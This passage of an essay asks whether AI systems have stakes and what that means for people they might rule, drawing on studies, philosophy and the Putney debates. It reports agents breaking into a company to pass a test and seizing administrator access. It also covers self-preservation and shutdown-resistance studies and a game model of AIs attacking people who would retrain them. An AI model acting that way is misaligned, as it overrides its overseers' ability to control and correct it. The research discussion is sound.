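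One of the investigators, writing for herself on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot. The incident also weakens a reassurance in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, which reports Palisade's view that current models can't plan well enough to carry out a serious strategy for preserving themselves. These agents weren't trying to preserve themselves, but they kept up a shared plan for days and broke into a company just to get a passing score.

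### Choices between tasks

If models care about anything, it might show in their everyday choices as well as in emergencies. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), researchers asked 20 language models to choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models chose shorter tasks for tedious work, such as alphabetizing, than for creative work. They also sought something like leisure and avoided questions whose honest answers would be useful but unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. The researchers argue that the models' training objectives do not explain many of these preferences, including the one for leisure.

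Making the models do the work is a better test than asking them what they like. If wanting something only means being disposed to choose it, these models want things. But people often write that alphabetizing is dull, so a model that picks the shorter list may have learned to choose as a bored person would, without being bored.

Another approach is to give models a choice in which they must give something up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), researchers had nine models play a game for points. In some rounds they told the model that the highest-scoring move would cause it pain of a given intensity, and in others that a lower-scoring move would give it pleasure. Four of the nine gave up points once the promised pain or pleasure was strong enough, but only one of these, Command R+, did so for both pain and pleasure however the researchers described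 the intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave up points to avoid pain but not to gain pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the slightest pain however many points they lost, possibly because their developers had trained them to avoid harm.

The researchers only *said* there would be pain. A person who believed a similar warning would be afraid of something she had felt before, but a model may have learned only how people use the word. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) raises this problem and adds that a model might treat the task as a comparison of intensity levels. It therefore uses scenarios with more direct consequences for a model.

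*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) examined both what models say and what they do. The researchers told models only that they were AI agents reading letters, and offered them coins for some choices. One model sometimes passed up an option that would have made it more productive. The researchers acknowledge that in some cases a model may have been choosing based only on the number of coins, with no preference about the letters. But they argue that if only coins mattered, every model should have earned as many as it could, and not all did. This shows that something besides coins affected the choices, though it could have been either confusion or concern.

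Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 for signs of welfare and reported in 2025 that it avoided harmful tasks and, in simulations, tended to end abusive conversations when it could. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, so we would expect this behaviour whether or not the conversations bothered it. The company said it remained very uncertain about Claude's moral status.

Researchers could also use choices like these to test for a preference for power. They could repeatedly let a model choose between writing a report itself and directing other agents who write it. If the model kept choosing to direct them even when the report came out worse, it would be giving up some of the report's quality in order to be in charge.

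### Telling a stake from a goal

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has worked out when an agent will interfere with its own shutdown button. In the setting that Thorstad describes, the agent can leave the button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or make someone more likely to press it. The result rests on six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. Under these assumptions, its choice depends only on which outcome it prefers, so it prevents the button from being pressed if it prefers what will happen without the press, and gets it pressed if it prefers what will happen afterwards.

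An agent with nothing except an assigned goal should thus turn itself off when that serves the goal. Let *U* be how well the task goes if the agent keeps running, and *P* how well it goes if the agent shuts down. The agent resists when *U* > *P*. Now suppose that it also counts its own shutdown as a loss of a fixed size *s*, whatever happens to the task. It then resists when

*U* > *P* − *s*.

Suppose an agent translates 80 of 100 letters correctly, and a newer model would get 85 right. If the agent has no wish to survive, it should step aside. If *s*, the value it places on surviving, equals 10 correct letters, it will stay, because 85 minus 10 is 75, which is less than 80. It will step aside only for a model that gets more than 90 right, so researchers can work out how many correct letters it would sacrifice to stay by finding the score at which it steps aside.

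A single result like this could still come from a badly worded prompt. The evidence would be stronger if the agent gave up a similar share of its results to stay running when it was keeping accounts or playing chess, and if this didn't depend on dramatic language or on whether it suspected a test. The closest existing experiment is Google DeepMind's final one, in which the models had handed in their answers and had nothing more to do, so any *s* above zero would have been a reason to resist. All three models complied every time, which is evidence against a strong wish to survive, though their disposition to follow instructions could have hidden a weak one.

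Another test changes the model's role and keeps everything else the same. *Existential Indifference* describes a test in which a model decides whether to replace an old system with a new one, sometimes as the old system and sometimes as the new. Some models invent costs of switching when they would be replaced, and dismiss equal costs when they would be the replacement. The quality of the work can't explain this difference. But the model may only be arguing for the side it was given, as a lawyer does, so researchers should also test whether it defends an old system that isn't itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* mentions work by Potter and colleagues on models that act to preserve *another* model, which makes this comparison important.

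Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". They mean that some evidence exists but has serious weaknesses, not that self-preservation is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds to expect models to behave the same way in real use, and all covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier. Uuk and colleagues add that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour might be too dangerous to run.

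Even a large and steady *s* would not prove that a machine minds being shut down. An engineer could reward a program for every hour it stays on, and it might then sacrifice letters to keep running without minding anything. On a desire theory of well-being, that might be enough to give it an interest in survival. People who think concern requires feeling would want evidence that the off switch can't provide.

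The comparable observation for power would be an agent keeping its access to other people's systems after it no longer needed that access. The Hugging Face incident is ambiguous here. The agent that had sent out hundreds of assignments seemed to drop the attack when its helpers found no link to its task, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time. On July 13, other agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR could not establish whether they used that control, or for what.

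## What a ruler's stake changes for the ruled

People who had to obey a machine would want to know what they could do about it, whether or not it wanted power. Subjects have bargained with, threatened, shamed and overthrown their rulers. If a machine could rule with nothing at stake, some of these methods would fail, but those that depend only on the ruler having a goal would still work.

### Threats and bargains

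A king who taxes his subjects too heavily may lower the tax if they threaten to revolt, because he wants to keep his throne. A program that calculates the tax by a fixed formula won't respond to threats. It won't take bribes either, which is the advantage the Albanian government claimed for Diella. A machine that plans how to raise as much revenue as it can over ten years has a reason to lower the tax if its subjects threaten to revolt, because a revolt would reduce its revenue. A merchant might also win an exemption by offering it computing power. The machine is open to threats and bribes because it has a goal, even if it doesn't mind failing.

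*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) bases a case for AI rights on this kind of leverage. Under current law, an AI system is property. If a system's goals overlap with a company's by 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, which gives the first system a reason to resist.

In their model of this conflict, each side can attack the other or ignore it. Attacking means trying to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as an attack. The table shows both sides' payoffs, with the AI systems' first. In the last column, AI systems have a few basic rights, so people choose between exploiting and ignoring them, and the AI systems choose between attacking and obeying.

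| AI systems | People | No AI rights | Basic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack (or exploit) | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Attack | Ignore | 5,000 and 0 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Ignore (or obey) | Attack (or exploit) | 0 and 5,000 | 1,500 and 3,500 |
| Ignore (or obey) | Ignore | 3,000 and 3,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Without rights, the AI systems do better by attacking, no matter what people do. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if people don't. The same is true for people, so this is a prisoner's dilemma: both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and only how they compare matters.

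The basic rights forbid people to delete an AI system or change its goals without its consent, but people can still make it work for them nearly all the time. With these rights, an AI system that gives in gets 1,500 instead of 0, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People still get more from exploiting AI systems (3,500) than from ignoring them (3,000), so people exploit and AI systems obey. Oddly, people would be less safe if they became kinder, because AI systems that were left alone would do best by attacking.

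This peace is also fragile. Suppose a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. Let *t* be the amount the rights give to AI systems that obey. The systems obey only if *t* is more than 1,000. People are left with 3,999 − *t*, and they prefer exploiting the systems to ignoring them only if this is more than 3,000, so *t* must be less than 999. No value of *t* meets both conditions. Salib and Goldstein add that people couldn't credibly promise to keep respecting such rights as AI systems became more capable.

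They therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A trade can benefit both sides, whereas basic rights make one side better off and the other worse off. People might, for example, offer computing power in return for a cancer cure. In the table, each side gets 3,000 from peace. Once trade raises that above 5,000, ignoring becomes the best response to being ignored. If trade were worth an extra 100 a year to each side, and later gains counted as much as earlier ones, this would take just over twenty years. Changing only these payoffs would not rule out war, because attacking would still be the best response to an attack. Each side would have to trust the other not to strike first.

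*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a forum essay sympathetic to the proposal, points out that a model with two players and two choices each simplifies a complex situation. The model treats people as a single player, which matters a great deal to those who would live with the result. A company that shuts down an AI system gets most of the benefit, while anyone might suffer if the system retaliates, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. People may therefore fail to keep the peace even when peace is best for them as a group.

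The model doesn't require an AI system to care about its payoff. Salib and Goldstein say they are interested only in how AI systems pursue goals, "conscious or otherwise". When they write that AI systems without rights have "nothing to lose", they mean that such a system already expects people to shut it down, so no further penalty could make its prospects worse. A prisoner awaiting execution is hard to deter for the same reason, though he has a great deal at stake. Property would give the AI system something to lose in this sense, but on the stake argument it would still have nothing at stake, however much it owned.

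The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power. People can switch off a weaker one, and a much stronger one might need nothing from them and risk nothing by attacking, so they would find it the hardest ruler to bargain with. Salib and Goldstein think it may be a long time before AI needs nothing from people, because even a machine that did everything better than people could gain by leaving some work to them. If an hour of its time is worth $1,000 when it designs drugs and $50 when it keeps accounts, it does better to pay a person $40 to keep the accounts while it designs drugs. But it would have no reason to hire the person if it could run another copy of itself for $30.

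Subjects have leverage when their ruler needs something they can provide or withhold. A ruler who needs nothing from them is hard to bargain with, even if that ruler minds every setback.

### Making a machine pay

Courts rely on the same kind of leverage when they hold people liable for the harm they do. Some legal scholars, such as Jack Balkin, think the only question about harm from AI is how to divide rights and duties among humans. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *How to Count AIs*. They argue that if a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be absurd for the law to be able to hold only Walmart liable. The employee knows what he is planning and can choose not to do it, while his managers may have no way to find out. AI agents likewise make many decisions that nobody reviews, and anyone who reviewed them all would lose most of the benefit of having an agent.

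Arbel and colleagues anticipate the objection that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain. They reply that they use words like "want" in "a purely behaviorist sense". In this sense, an agent wants something if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring that thing about. A fine can deter such an agent if the fine would hinder the agent's goal and the agent can find out about the fine.

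For example, an agent that runs an online shop and tries to make its balance as large as possible could earn $300 by cheating a customer. It has an even chance of being caught and fined $1,000, so cheating would cost it $500 in fines on average, and it does better to be honest. An agent with only $200 to lose would pay $100 on average, so the fine wouldn't deter it. The calculation is the same whether or not either agent would feel anything about the fine.

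The fine also has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to her sister, no punishment will deter her. AI agents are harder to tell apart than twins, because they can copy themselves, split up, merge and vanish. Arbel and colleagues therefore propose the *A-corp*, a company that people own and AI agents run. It would hold money and computing power, and every act in its name would need a digital certificate. The agents in charge would have a reason to keep the certificate from agents with other goals, which could use it to spend the company's assets on those goals. Over time each company should settle on a fairly consistent set of goals, and a court could set those goals back by taking the company's money.

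This would not work on every machine. An agent whose only task ends tonight has no use for money next month, so a fine due then gives it no reason to behave. An agent can also use any assets that a court could later take from it, which is a more serious problem. An A-corp rich enough to fear a fine may also be rich enough to buy up a town's housing. Arbel and colleagues answer that machines will seek resources anyway, and that authorities can monitor, tax and confiscate what an A-corp owns more easily than what an agent has hidden.

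That is a good reason to prefer A-corps to secret accounts, but it depends on courts that the machine doesn't control. Liability works on a powerful company as long as someone else can enforce judgments against it. It works much less well on whoever rules the country, whether that is a machine or a king.

### Masters with and without a will

A machine might treat its subjects well without being threatened or bribed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even the luckiest pets are not free. A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner allows it.

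Sparrow draws on Pettit's republican theory, in which even a kind master dominates people who have no control over his power. A government can avoid dominating its citizens only if they can challenge what it does and, in the end, overthrow it. By assumption, nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. It might consult people before every decision, but it could stop consulting them whenever it chose.

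People could try to build a machine that cannot want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose this limit on a superintelligence, or that a machine with fixed desires would still be an agent. He also thinks fixing its desires would be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might come to differ from theirs.

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that if Sparrow is right, people should also hope that there is no God, even a perfectly good one. An all-powerful God could interfere in their lives whenever he chose, and they couldn't remove him from power. Luck accepts that both God and a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, but he denies that people should want as much freedom as possible.

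Luck compares two futures in which a friendly AI helps people become rich and decadent, and they decide to protect their luxury by destroying every alien civilization that might threaten it. In the first future, the AI can't act against their interests, so they succeed. In the second, the AI can, and it stops them. Luck thinks the second AI is clearly better, even though it dominates people. He concludes that people should want only "optimal" freedom, which leaves room for someone to interfere when that is the right thing to do. He adds that parents have a similar power over their children, and that taking it away altogether would do the children more harm than good.

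The second future is better, but mainly because of what happens to the aliens. That is a reason to let the machine stop people from attacking others, a much smaller power than deciding how they live. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because children grow up, and until they do, courts can take them away from parents who abuse them. Luck himself is not confident that a real superintelligence would interfere only for the right reasons. If it interfered for the wrong reasons, its subjects could do nothing about it, which was Sparrow's complaint.

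Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, start from the same republican theory and reach a nearly opposite conclusion, that machines can make people freer. A police officer who may search anyone he reasonably suspects has a lot of choice about whom to search. Even if he is fair, a passerby depends on his judgment and has a reason to be polite to him. She has no such reason to be polite to a red-light camera. Sparks and Jayaram argue that automated systems can't dominate anyone because they have "neither wills nor intentions", and that replacing officials with them leaves people less subject to the will of others.

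One objection is that the system carries out the will of whoever set it up. Sparks and Jayaram accept this for a bank's automated loan system, which serves the bankers' interests. They reply that even a rule made by the powerful is better than their moods, because people can learn the rule and plan around it. For a system to really reduce domination, they argue, the people's representatives must introduce it, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must consider only factors that everyone could accept. These conditions will not satisfy a republican who thinks that social structures can dominate people without a dominator, since a system without a will could still enforce an unequal status.

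Sparrow and the defenders of automation can both be right, because they are discussing different machines. Sparrow describes a machine with wants and "whims", which could decide tomorrow to stop being kind. Sparks and Jayaram describe one that applies rules, and they set aside advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", which they considered remote. Replacing an official with a camera leaves one fewer will in the chain of command, but a superintelligence in the same job would be a new master with a will of its own.

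It is hard to say whether a language model that decides disability claims has a will. It has no formula to apply, and weighs doctors' letters against one another much as an official would. Its decision might depend on how a claimant phrases her letter, and claimants might learn to write in a tone it favors, as courtiers learned to flatter a king. The model may have a will if that means pursuing a goal by making choices that no rule settles in advance, but it may not if having a will means caring about the outcome. Only the first sense matters for whether a claimant depends on the model's choices, so she would not be free just because the model had no stake in them.

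### A permanent fixed interest

Being able to rule is different from having the right to rule. In the autumn of 1647, after Parliament had defeated King Charles I in the first English Civil War, soldiers and officers of its army met at Putney, near London, to discuss a new constitution. Some of them, and the civilian radicals known as Levellers, wanted many more men to be able to vote. In the counties, only men who owned freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year could vote.

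Henry Ireton, one of the army's senior officers, defended a property requirement for voting. He held that nobody had a right to share in governing the country without "a permanent fixed interest in this kingdom", meaning land or membership in one of the corporations that controlled trade. A tenant with a short lease could leave if things went badly, but a landowner had to live with the laws he helped to make. Ireton also feared that if men could claim the vote by natural right, they could claim other people's property by the same right.

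Colonel Thomas Rainsborough answered that "the poorest he that is in England hath a life to live", as the greatest does. He argued that a man should have to obey a government only if he had first consented to it. When Ireton expressed fear for property, Rainsborough replied that God's law already forbids theft. He also asked what the soldiers had fought for if the rich were to go on ruling them.

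Ireton's "interest" mostly meant exposure to loss, and he used it to decide who *should* have political power. He did not claim that men without land were unable to have it. Many of the soldiers owned none, yet their army had beaten the king and marched into London that August. Ireton had to argue against giving them the vote because they could have used it.

A stake in the country also doesn't guarantee that a ruler will treat its people well. Landowners had a stake in high rents, and Aristotle's tyrant ruled for his own advantage. The ruled need a ruler whose stake is close to theirs. Sparks and Jayaram mention a republican ideal with a similar purpose, that people who make the law should have to live under it. An automated judge will never stand trial in its own court, though in practice most human judges won't either.

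Nobody at Putney was thinking of machines, so applying the debate to them is an inference. If the law allowed an AI-run company to own land, the company might meet Ireton's requirement even though a farm laborer did not. Rainsborough's argument seems less favorable to machines, because it starts from people who have lives to live. But if courts could punish AI agents directly, someone might argue that the agents also live under the government and that it therefore needs their consent.

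Another argument from Putney fits present machines better. Maximilian Petty, a Leveller, was willing to deny the vote to servants and apprentices because they depended on the will of other men. Whether or not that justified excluding servants, the concern applies to AI agents, because a company that controlled a million of them would in effect have a million votes if each agent had one. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by proposing only rights like property and contract rights, and they think political rights for AI systems are probably unnecessary.

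### Punishment, apology and removal

Imagine that a machine runs a town's water supply and cuts off a street for a week because it misjudged demand. The residents want the town to take the machine out of service, they want someone to punish it, and they want an apology.

Taking a machine out of service requires only that someone else be able to do it. The machine doesn't need to have a goal or mind losing its position. Once it is removed, the residents are as safe from its mistakes as they would be after firing a human manager. This makes removal the most important kind of answerability for people who live under machines, and Sparrow thinks a superintelligence would take it away. But the residents can't disgrace a machine. A human manager who loses her job may also lose her friends' respect, and fear of this may have kept her careful for years.

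Punishment has several purposes, and they require different things of the one punished:

- **Compensation** requires money, which could come from the machine's budget or from its owner.
- **Deterrence** requires a goal that the penalty would set back, and a machine that can predict this.
- **Retribution** requires that the penalty be bad for the one who suffers it. If nothing can be bad for the machine, the residents can't make it suffer what they think it deserves.

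They should also ask who really pays. If the machine covers a fine by raising the price of water, they are punishing themselves.

An apology requires the most. The machine could admit its mistake, explain how it happened, and change its methods to prevent another, which would be worth more than the apologies many officials give. But someone who apologizes sincerely also regrets what she did, and regret is a kind of concern. If the machine has no such concern, its "I'm sorry" is at best a polite way of saying that it has fixed the problem. People want sincere apologies from whoever has power, but a human manager who felt no remorse would still have been running the water supply, so the ability to apologize sincerely can't be a condition of having power.

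Officials judge citizens, but citizens also judge officials, and can blame or resent them for ill will or indifference. Officials are vulnerable to this because they are people. In a caste system, by contrast, the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones, which is part of what makes the castes unequal. People can criticize an automated system and complain about it, but Sparks and Jayaram argue that it makes no sense to resent something without a will. The two think this may explain why people feel uneasy about automated decisions, even fair ones.

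They are not sure how much this matters. A marriage would lack something essential if neither partner's reproaches could hurt the other, but they admit that a society isn't like a marriage. Many people would gladly give up the chance to resent the water manager in return for a reliable supply, but might feel differently about a judge who sent them to prison.

The residents could blame the engineers who designed the machine, since engineers can feel blame. Sparks and Jayaram expect this to become harder as the designers get further from the machine's decisions. An engineer who left the company ten years ago can say she never foresaw a summer this dry, and that may be true.
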